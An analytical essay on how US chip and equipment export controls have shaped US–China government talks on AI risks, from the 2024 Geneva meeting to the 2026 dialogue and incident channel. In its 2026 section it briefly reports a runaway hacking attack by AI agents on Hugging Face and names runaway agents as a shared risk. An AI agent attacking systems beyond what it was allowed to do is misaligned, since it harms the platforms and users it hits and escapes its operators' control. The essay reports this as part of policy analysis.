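# Export controls and technology denial as obstacles to US–China security talks on AI

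## What are the controls, and what are the security talks on AI?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the advanced chips used for AI and the machines that make them. These restrictions are export controls, legal rules that ban or require a license for the sale or transfer of goods, software, technology or services to foreign buyers. They are part of a wider policy of technology denial, which means using export controls, sanctions, investment limits or pressure on allies to keep a rival from obtaining a technology. China has responded with countermeasures, including limits on its rare earth exports. Over the same period the two governments have tried to discuss the dangers of AI, once in Geneva in May 2024 and then, after two years without a second round, in several meetings in 2026.

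The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its rule of 7 October 2022 set the pattern for later rules.

### How a chip control works

BIS began with private letters to two American designers of AI chips, Nvidia and AMD. The letters, sent in late August 2022, limited what the companies could export to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Six weeks later, BIS published a rule that applied to every seller.

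The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) chose which chips to control by their performance. A chip came under control if it met two thresholds at once. The threshold for calculation was based on the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip met this threshold if the product was 4,800 or more. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers meets it exactly (600 × 8 = 4,800), as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest product counts.

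In 2022, the threshold for communication was 600 gigabytes a second, counting data both sent to and received from other chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that must keep passing results to one another, so slow links can leave fast chips idle. But the control covered only chips that passed both thresholds, so a chip that passed the arithmetic threshold but had links of 500 gigabytes a second fell outside it. BIS updated the rule a year later, according to ICAS's *Trade 'n Tech Dispatch* (2024), a newsletter from a Washington think tank.

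A seller needs a licence from BIS to send a chip above the control threshold to China, as does anyone transferring one between holders inside China. This applies to every buyer, whether a university or an arms maker. The requirement is strict because officials apply a "presumption of denial", refusing a licence unless the applicant persuades them to grant it. BIS expected the chip provisions to bring in about 1,600 extra applications a year. The system comes close to a ban, but an administration can relax it by approving more applications. According to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), Trump chose in late 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip below the company's best but good enough to worry China hawks in Washington.

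American companies design many of these chips but foreign factories make them, so a law covering only goods that leave American ports would miss most of the trade. BIS dealt with this through a foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad falls under US law if it is over the threshold, the seller knows it is going to China, and it meets one of two further conditions. Either the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or the factory that made it, or a major component of that factory, is a product of such technology. So a Taiwanese plant that uses American-derived equipment to make a chip for a buyer in Shanghai may need permission from the US government, even though the chip never enters the United States.

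### The official reason

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a military reason for the controls. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decisions, planning and logistics, and of autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. China was also using it, the bureau wrote, to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons and to surveil citizens. In the bureau's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Alan Estevez, the responsible under secretary, said the aim was to keep sensitive technologies with military applications from China's "military, intelligence, and security services".

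BIS's evidence for this is more specific on supercomputers than on AI. It named the National University of Defense Technology, which had been a concern since at least 2015 and whose Tianhe supercomputers it believed were used for nuclear weapons work. For AI, it pointed to China's announced intention to lead the world by 2030 and to the kinds of military use just described.

The rule is also much broader than its rationale. BIS explained the gap by citing "military-civil fusion", China's strategy of removing the barriers between its defence industry and civilian research and business. If an exporter cannot tell which Chinese buyers work for the army, a control that depends on knowing the buyer will fail, so BIS controlled the chip itself. Even if that reasoning is sound, a Chinese laboratory with no military customers faces the same presumption of denial as one that has them.

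### Equipment controls and the Entity List

The equipment controls are meant to stop a country that cannot buy chips from learning to make them. Unlike the chip control, they could not rely on a single performance figure, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed particular tools by what they can do, such as machines that lay down films of cobalt or tungsten in structures a few nanometres across. BIS then added a control on destinations. Any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, needs a licence if the seller knows that it will help to make chips at a Chinese factory working beyond a certain level. In 2022, BIS set that level at 16 or 14 nanometres or below for logic chips with modern transistor designs, 18 nanometres or less for working memory, and 128 layers or more for flash storage. BIS applies a presumption of denial to licences for Chinese-owned factories and decides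 case by case for factories owned by multinationals.

The rule also covers American engineers, who need a licence to service a foreign machine at such a factory even if the machine has no American content. Chipmaking tools need constant attention from people who know them. The chip control limits how much computing power China can buy this year, while the equipment controls, if they hold, limit how much it can produce for itself later. The equipment controls are therefore more serious for a government that plans to do without American suppliers.

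The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of named foreign organisations that may receive controlled US items only under licence. An organisation can be added if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it is involved, or may become involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests. In October 2022 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list to cover more foreign-made goods. The 28 included supercomputing centres, several universities and companies known for commercial AI, such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. A listing restricts supplies to an organisation but does not forbid anyone to meet or talk to it.

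A committee decides who goes on the list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department chairs it, the departments of State, Defense and Energy have seats, and the Treasury joins "where appropriate". The members can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one or change its entry. A single department can therefore keep a Chinese company on the list, and a diplomat who wanted to offer a removal in exchange for something would first need every member to agree.

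A Chinese organisation may also end up on the Entity List because its government fails to act. A companion rule from the same day covered end-use checks, in which US officials verify that goods have gone where the buyer said they would. If the host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a separate "Unverified List" and, after a further 60-day process, move it to the Entity List.

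### Why chips?

AI also depends on data, skilled people, electricity and ideas, and a government could try to withhold any of these. Chips are the most convenient to withhold. Training an advanced model and running it for millions of users both take large numbers of them, and few firms can make the best ones. They are also physical objects that someone has to ship, whereas anyone with the file can copy a finished model. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, observes in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) that even Nvidia depends mainly on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to fabricate its most advanced products, and that the supply chain also includes special memory and packaging in other countries. Cai describes the American approach since 2022 as a search for "control points" along this chain.

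Cai does not think the search has achieved its larger purpose, and cites the Chinese model Kimi K3 as proof that the restrictions have not kept Chinese developers from approaching the frontier. That seems right, but it does not show how much closer they would have come with all the chips they wanted, and Cai also calls advanced chips China's most conspicuous bottleneck.

### Who talks to whom

American and Chinese officials discuss AI in several settings. Newspapers tend to call all of them "talks", but a dispute over chips may stop one kind of contact without affecting another.

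The highest-level talks are the leaders' summits. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, with a fourth meeting expected in Miami in December. Leaders can settle issues their subordinates cannot, but their meetings are brief and have to cover every issue together. In Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese account of the Washington summit, AI is item seven, after tariffs and narcotics and just before the lease of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. In Shenzhen, the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes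 linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved.

Below the summits, the two governments hold dialogues on AI itself. The State Department sought the 2024 Geneva meeting, according to ICAS. In 2026 the Treasury took over the lead. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as head of the American delegation, and his counterpart in the September preparations was Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The Washington summit then established the US–China "Super Intelligence" Dialogue, or SI Dialogue, so named because Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue".

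A finance ministry is a little odd as the lead on this subject, and Cai's account of the departments suggests why that matters. According to Cai, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies think about worst cases and whether a technology would strengthen China's forces. The Treasury thinks about capital and financial instruments, Commerce weighs security against the markets of American firms, and State considers whether allies will follow. Bessent also handles tariffs and investment with China, so a dialogue under him is close to the bargaining over trade. Even so, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, the proposal left out chip controls. Diplomats call this compartmentalisation, which means keeping talks on one issue going whatever happens on the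 others. The opposite, linkage, makes progress on one issue depend on concessions on another.

The two militaries have their own contacts, and in September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Xinhua listed this separately from the eight items on which the leaders had agreed. The memorandum concerns crises in general, so it would apply to AI only where an AI system had caused or worsened a crisis. Such military contact is clearly a security channel, meaning a line of official contact that is run by or includes defence, intelligence or national security officials. Whether the SI Dialogue is also a security channel depends on which officials join Bessent.

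Experts, some of them former officials, also meet unofficially in what diplomats call Track II talks, and report back to their governments. Participants can speak more freely because they cannot commit a state to anything. Proposals from outside government have gone further than the official texts. By September 2026, according to The Straits Times, American and Chinese security experts were urging both governments to put nuclear systems off limits to AI interference, let only humans decide on serious cyberattacks, and set up a hotline for cases where an autonomous system misbehaves.

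### What the security officials want

The fear behind these proposals is that one side will mistake an accident for an attack. If an AI system built in one country interfered with the other's nuclear command network, the defenders could see the interference and might be able to trace where it came from. But they could not tell whether anybody had ordered it, and they might have only minutes to decide. Cai, writing from Shanghai, also ranks military miscalculation as the most urgent area for cooperation between the two countries.

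Both governments have agreed on one remedy, an incident channel through which either can quickly warn the other of a serious AI incident. A government that ordered an attack and wants to hide it will report a malfunction, just as a government whose system had really malfunctioned would, so the warning helps only if the receiver has some independent reason to believe it. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the United States expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". These exchanges may complement the channel, though Bessent did not say so, because a government that knows how the other tests its models is better placed to judge its account of a malfunction.

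Much of this has yet to be put into practice. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident when it announced the channel. In mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Washington also does not want the talks to lead to common rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead. The Americans are asking only for warning when something goes wrong, some knowledge of how China tests its models, and human control over dangerous decisions.

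The United States is asking China for this restraint and this information while denying it the chips and machines used to develop the technology. Chinese officials have to decide how much to tell a government that has said it intends to limit what China can build.

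## What happened when China raised the controls at Geneva in 2024?

Chinese officials met an American delegation in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first official talks between the two countries on AI, and used part of the meeting to protest against US export controls. The United States had said beforehand that it would not negotiate over the controls, and it tightened them again that December. The two governments did not agree on another round of talks until Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The controls probably did some damage to the dialogue, but other causes explain more of the two-year gap.

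### Six months of preparation

Biden and Xi agreed to the talks at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. AI was one of three main agreements at that summit, alongside military contacts and fentanyl, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (2024) traces the decision to hold a first meeting in spring 2024 to a conversation that January in Bangkok between Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister. Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024) instead dates the agreement to April, when Wang met Secretary of State Antony Blinken in Beijing.

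The agenda allowed both sides to raise complaints, so China was within the terms of the meeting when it brought up the controls. China's foreign ministry announced that the two sides would discuss technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). American officials likewise described the meeting as a chance to state "respective areas of concern". They came with their own complaint about China's use of AI in its military and security services.

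Senior US officials, who insisted on anonymity, had also told reporters on a press call the Friday before the meeting that the talks would not promote technical collaboration or joint frontier research, "and our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) has the fullest quotation, and Martina and Hunnicutt quote the same words. There seems to be no official transcript to check them against. The White House list of briefings for that week includes a call on 13 May about China's "unfair trade practices", but not the call about AI.

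The officials ruled out negotiation but not discussion, so an American delegate could listen to a complaint about chips and explain the policy without offering to change it. In the same briefing, the officials said it was worth opening a channel for communication "on these issues".

The Americans would not bargain and expected no joint statement, but they had another reason to meet. In Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, one of the officials said that other countries would take American ideas about safe AI more seriously if they saw the United States engaging with China. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Han that China hoped to gain insight and influence, and to look like a responsible power. Both governments could achieve much of this just by attending.

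### Who was in the room

About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy. Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The delegation also included officials from the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS.

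Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the science and technology ministry, the industry and information technology ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Some of these bodies deal with industries that the controls had hit.

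Neither government listed any participants from a defence ministry or an intelligence agency. The Geneva talks count as a security channel because Chhabra held a post at the NSC. China sent diplomats and officials from civilian ministries. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, describes the participants as "mid-level".

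### The two readouts

Each government published a summary, or readout, the next day. The White House released the American one as *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Yang's department posted the Chinese one on its WeChat account, and Geopolitechs, a blog on Chinese technology policy, reproduced it with an English translation.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
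|---|---|---|
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | in-depth, professional and constructive |
| What they discussed | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | Risks of the technology, global governance and each side's other concerns |
| Aims for AI | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "beneficial, safe, and fair" |
| Benefits | Sustainable development in rich and poor countries | Economic and social development |
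| International rules | A global consensus built on the American aims | A widely accepted framework, with the United Nations in the lead |
| Complaint | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | "a stern stance" on US restrictions and pressure |
| Next steps | Open lines of communication, as part of "responsibly managing competition" | Carrying out what the two leaders agreed in San Francisco |
| Other side's complaint | No mention | No mention |

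Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's, so the American statement did not mention export controls. Neither government described the reply to its complaint or announced a date for another meeting. Neither mentioned nuclear weapons, although The Japan Times reported that officials had stressed a shared wish to avoid a nuclear war started by a computer.

The usual English translation is slightly milder than the Chinese text. The phrase translated as "issues of mutual concern" means the concerns of each side, which need not be shared. The word translated as "pressure" is closer to "suppression", which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times uses in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024).

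Even so, China only protested against the controls in its text. It did not resort to linkage, which would have meant making further talks depend on the United States easing them. It said that it was willing to strengthen communication with other countries, "including the United States". Similarly, an expert cited in Global Times, Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thought that American hardliners would not change their attitude but that China still hoped to cooperate.

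The American complaint is harder to interpret. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that Watson did not specify the kind of misuse. In the earlier briefing, officials had objected to how China was deploying AI in its military and national security sectors. If Watson meant the same thing, the two complaints belonged to a single dispute, because China was objecting to controls that BIS had justified by pointing to military use.

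### What can be known about a closed meeting

The readouts show who attended and that each side complained, but not how long the delegates spent on chips or whether the argument prevented them from discussing anything else. The only evidence on those points is the recollections of people who were there, most of which came out two years later.

Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. The newspaper did not give their nationalities, but it describes disappointment on the American side.

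This account fits the Chinese readout and comes from four witnesses, but there are reasons for some caution. "High hopes" is hard to reconcile with the fact that officials had told reporters to expect no deliverables, and "quickly" is vague for a seven-hour meeting. The account is also gloomier than the public statements from 2024. Both governments expressed satisfaction with the opportunity to talk, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), though officials may also say such things after poor meetings.

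Two Americans who worked on the issue also disagree about why the Chinese delegation behaved as it did. Sullivan thinks China really did find extreme risks from advanced AI abstract, because its companies were concentrating on using the technology in factories and other industries. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese were so uninterested or ignorant, and points out that Chinese engineers watch American AI closely.

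If Sullivan is right, the Chinese had little to say about runaway AI, and lifting the controls would not have changed that. If Remler is right, they may have understood the danger well and chosen to spend the meeting on the controls because they wanted something from Washington there. The published accounts do not settle which explanation is right, and both could be partly true of a delegation drawn from so many ministries.

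### Chhabra's double role

Chhabra, who heard the protest for the White House, had helped create the policy that provoked it. In February 2020, while at a Georgetown University research centre, he co-wrote a report urging the United States and its allies to coordinate the terms on which they exported leading AI chips to China. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* reports that in 2022 Chhabra and a White House colleague, Jason Matheny, had breakfast with Alan Estevez, then the new head of BIS, and told him they were planning something big and would need his help. Several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's skill and determination inside the bureaucracy were central to making the chip strategy happen.

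Chhabra wrote the rule with others. Estevez recalled that the Commerce Department wanted narrower restrictions than the White House did. The two men "argued all the time", in Estevez's words, about how to constrain China, but they agreed on doing so.

A week before the rule came out, Chhabra explained the reasoning behind such controls at an event published as Brookings' *Global China* (2022). He said it made no sense to restrict a technology that China could copy overnight or that a foreign competitor would sell in America's place, and that the best targets were hard to reproduce, such as chipmaking tools. He also said that the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead no longer suited the circumstances, and that the United States should try to extend its "absolute advantage".

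Tarun Chhabra was later franker about AI in a September 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said that the development of language models had been "a big focus" of the 2022 controls. He added that nuclear modelling and weapons design had been the easiest uses to explain, but that the controls would not greatly affect them. BIS had led its public case for the controls with those uses. Chhabra, who led the American side in the talks on the dangers of advanced AI, had therefore been trying for about three years to slow China's progress towards it.

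This arrangement had some advantages. Chhabra could explain the controls with authority and take the Chinese complaint back to the people who made the policy, whereas a diplomat with no part in it could only have passed the complaint on. Washington could also be confident that he would not relax the chip controls in exchange for a vague promise about safety. Chhabra argued in the ChinaTalk interview that a government needs someone at the table whose whole job is technological competition, because trade and the wider relationship with China otherwise crowd it out.

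But when ChinaTalk asked Chhabra how the Biden administration had imposed so many restrictions without provoking the retaliation that came in 2025, he said officials had decided which actions they needed to take and had kept a diplomatic channel open to explain them. This was meant to let Washington take all those steps "while trying to mitigate that blowback". He was speaking of diplomacy with China in general and did not mention Geneva. But if the AI talks were part of the same strategy, one of their uses was to make the controls easier to sustain. A Chinese official who suspected this would have had reason to be guarded about safety too.

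No such reaction is on record. The Chinese readout only names Chhabra as a co-chair. A different American would probably not have got further, because any envoy would have had to repeat the government's refusal to negotiate. Chhabra was not looking for a way to relax that policy. In written testimony to the Senate, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called for stricter controls and said that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough. By then he was head of national security at the AI company Anthropic.

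### Why there was no second round under Biden

Neither government had announced a date for another meeting, so the dialogue could lapse without anyone cancelling it. This makes the cause hard to identify, because officials seldom give a reason for letting talks lapse, as they usually do when they cancel them.

The timing counts against the controls as the main obstacle to talks. They were 19 months old when China came to Geneva, and Washington had already tightened them once. China sent a delegation even though it knew it would get no concession. Contact continued afterwards, and the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2024) announced another trip to China by American officials that August.

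In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, although their dispute over technology continued. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), the leaders also discussed economics and national security, and each side's concerns about the other's policies. The AI agreement was narrow and required neither country to reveal anything about its models or give up any chips.

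The controls could still have harmed the talks indirectly. If the Chinese used the meeting to protest the controls, and the Americans thought it a waste of time, the Americans would have been less eager to arrange another. Nobody has documented this, but it is consistent with the attendees' disappointment.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Americans privately blamed the make-up of the Chinese team. They complained that China had sent mainly diplomats and general policy officials, and that the discussions did not seriously engage with the risks of the most advanced models. The Chinese list did include the science ministry and the internet regulator, though this does not show whether they sent engineers or administrators. The leaders of the American team were also policy officials, and the Americans had ruled out technical collaboration before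 the meeting, which limited what a Chinese engineer could have done there.

Washington's next move also weakens this explanation. In November 2024, the same month as the meeting in Peru, it hosted a gathering in San Francisco of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their dangers. Geopolitechs reports that it did not invite China. If the problem at Geneva had been a shortage of Chinese experts, Washington could have invited some to San Francisco. The decision fits better with the American position before Geneva, which was to talk to China about risk but do the technical work with other countries.

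The US election probably mattered more, though the evidence is circumstantial. The Geneva talks took place less than six months before the vote. Sullivan believes that Xi and Wang took the talks seriously but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected "a longer-term process". A government in no hurry had little reason to put effort into talks with an administration that might soon be gone. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese observers also doubt that any American commitment will survive a change of government. Waiting for the election result may explain why officials did not arrange a second technical meeting, but China was still dealing with Biden, since the two sides reached the agreement in Peru after his party had lost.

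### Trump's first year

After January 2025 the main obstacle was in Washington. Sullivan says he advised the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found its approach to AI "far more laissez-faire" and its members not "particularly interested". He is not a neutral witness to his successors' conduct, but Geopolitechs, whose author takes part in Track II talks, also describes the administration as cold towards the dialogue for most of 2025. RSIS had warned a week after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

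The attitude went beyond a few officials. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal discussions with China on governing AI. They saw AI development as a race that one country would win, and wanted to move faster.

The two governments kept talking about AI in 2025, but mostly about chips. According to WIRED, Trump restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip useful for some AI work, and then reversed himself, offering licences in return for a share of the revenue. Late in the year he loosened the controls further by deciding to allow sales of the stronger H200. Neither step revived the safety dialogue, though relaxing the controls should have helped at least a little if they were what had kept China away. However, Trump's officials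 had shown little interest in holding the meeting.

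## How did talks restart in 2026 while the controls grew?

The Trump administration was cool towards AI talks with China until the spring of 2026. On 24 April a US Treasury official told the media that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing the following month, Geopolitechs reported. The two sides would discuss how to coordinate on AI safety and on threats from non-state actors, such as criminal hackers and terrorist groups.

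Leaders or senior ministers met four times over the next seven months and agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Three days before the fourth meeting, BIS announced a rule extending the chip controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### Why Washington came back

The week before the Beijing summit, Geopolitechs suggested that one AI model, Anthropic's Mythos, might explain much of the change. Mythos was very good at finding software flaws that let intruders in. It could also quickly assemble exploit chains, which use several flaws in sequence to take control of a system. Most of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic limited access to its own researchers, a few partners and vetted security specialists. Singapore's cyber agency wrote to every operator of the country's critical information infrastructure, asking boards and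 senior managers to reassess the danger.

Although an American company controlled the model, the alarm was a reason to talk to China because American officials and executives expected Chinese developers to have something similar soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put China six to twelve months behind Mythos. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, reportedly found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of seven months.

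Because the lag was so short, the United States could not contain the danger alone. If American companies restricted access to such models and Chinese companies did not, as Geopolitechs points out, hackers could get the same abilities from China. And if Washington made developers submit their models for review before release, American companies would slow down and Chinese ones would catch up, unless Beijing did the same. An official could therefore want China in the talks out of concern for either safety or competition.

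The blog acknowledges that this explanation is an inference from timing and "fragments of information", but the Treasury's emphasis on non-state actors supports it, as do Bessent's later remarks. In September he told the broadcaster CNBC that he wanted the two countries to agree on the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors in cyberspace. By then he had an American example. The Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that he blamed OpenAI's management for a runaway hacking attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools, and said the laboratories could slow their research at any time.

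Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the global AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. That cannot explain the original decision to seek talks, because the Treasury had announced its plans almost three months earlier, but it could explain some of the later American interest. The same commentators correctly expected Washington to tighten its controls whatever happened in the talks.

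### Beijing in May

China was slow to confirm the plan. On 7 May a reporter asked the foreign ministry who would lead the Chinese side, after The Wall Street Journal had named Bessent as the likely American lead. The ministry said it had "no information available at this time". The newspaper expected recurring talks on models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state groups using powerful open-source tools.

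Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who said on 19 May that Trump and Xi had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Guo's brief statement gave no date, agenda or head of delegation, and did not mention chips. By then Washington was licensing sales of the H200 chip to China, but its limits on more powerful chips remained.

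Four months passed before the dialogue began. In July, Reuters reported that officials were planning to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that this would be the first AI dialogue with China under the Trump administration. Officials planned to discuss the risks of the most powerful models and the tensions from competition over them. Asia Times also expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda, which would have given the Americans their own complaint about technology.

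### New York in September

He Lifeng and Bessent met in New York on Sunday 20 September for the eighth round of trade consultations. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, also took part. Xinhua's short report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade, with a sentence on AI at the end.

The Chinese commerce ministry gave a fuller account four days later, published in English in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It said the delegations had discussed reciprocal tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and extending an earlier trade arrangement reached in Kuala Lumpur. They had also held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", and follow-up work would go through the same mechanism. In the Chinese version, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* by the state broadcaster's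 news service (央视新闻), the spokesman named He and Bessent as the two countries' leads.

Bessent told CNBC that he and Vice Premier He had agreed to set up a formal dialogue, including an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. According to Stan, the United States proposed alerts about AI incidents that amount to national security threats. These alerts would not cover every serious malfunction, and each government would have to decide quickly whether a failure threatens security. A government could reasonably hesitate to report a fault it only half understands, even though an early warning would be most useful at that stage.

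### The White House summit

Xi's state visit began three days later. On 24 September he and Trump spoke publicly about AI. The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) describes this as the first time they had jointly addressed warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as opposition to new guardrails. China had criticised the chip controls before the meeting.

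The White House published the results on the Friday evening in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own text on the Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, which are nearly identical. The two countries would have a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. Neither passage mentions chips or export controls.

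The American and Chinese texts differ slightly. The Americans wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, while the Chinese wrote that the two countries had agreed to establish it. The American text puts the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese text puts it "in November 2026". The American wording would allow an earlier meeting, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also says November, and calls the meeting "the next round". The Chinese government therefore seems to count New York as the first round of a new series, leaving out Geneva.

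The name matters more as evidence that an American description of what the leaders agreed did not match what Beijing then published. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept using "AI" in its own text. Xi may have agreed out of politeness, or only for English documents.

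CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), an account from Manila, more harshly described the visit as having more pomp than substance. That seems slightly unfair on AI, since the governments had agreed only to talk in May, and by late September they had met once, set a month for the next meeting and accepted the idea of a warning line.

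### The run-up to Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. In the same speech, he warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

Two days later the state newspaper China Daily (中国日报) replied in an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026). It accused the United States of contradicting itself by advocating cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. But it also called for more dialogue and cooperation, which its headline described as good for controlling risks. The newspaper treated the controls as evidence of American bad faith without asking Beijing to stay out of talks.

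The United States had meanwhile signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. On 16 November a reporter asked whether the agreement would affect the leaders' meeting. The foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" groups in AI, then said the two sides were still in contact about the meeting, according to 曾 (2026) in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, a report for a Chinese news agency.

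### The rule on rented computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), for public inspection that same day. The earlier controls applied when somebody shipped a chip to China or to a Chinese company. But a company can train a model without owning any chips. It can rent time on thousands of them in a foreign data centre, send its data over the internet and download the finished model. The new rule is meant to close this route.

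Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, and the data centre can be anywhere. Suppose a Japanese firm buys American chips for a site near Osaka and plans to rent much of its capacity to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company. A seller who knows of this plan needs a licence because the customer's ultimate parent is Chinese, even though the chips stay in Japan.

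The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after its chips have arrived. Whoever makes the transfer, including the owner or operator, must then get a licence. A data centre that was already supplying Chinese companies on a large scale when the rule took effect on 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue, or it risks losing access to future exports. Sellers and data centres must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, since a small renting company could be a front for a larger one.

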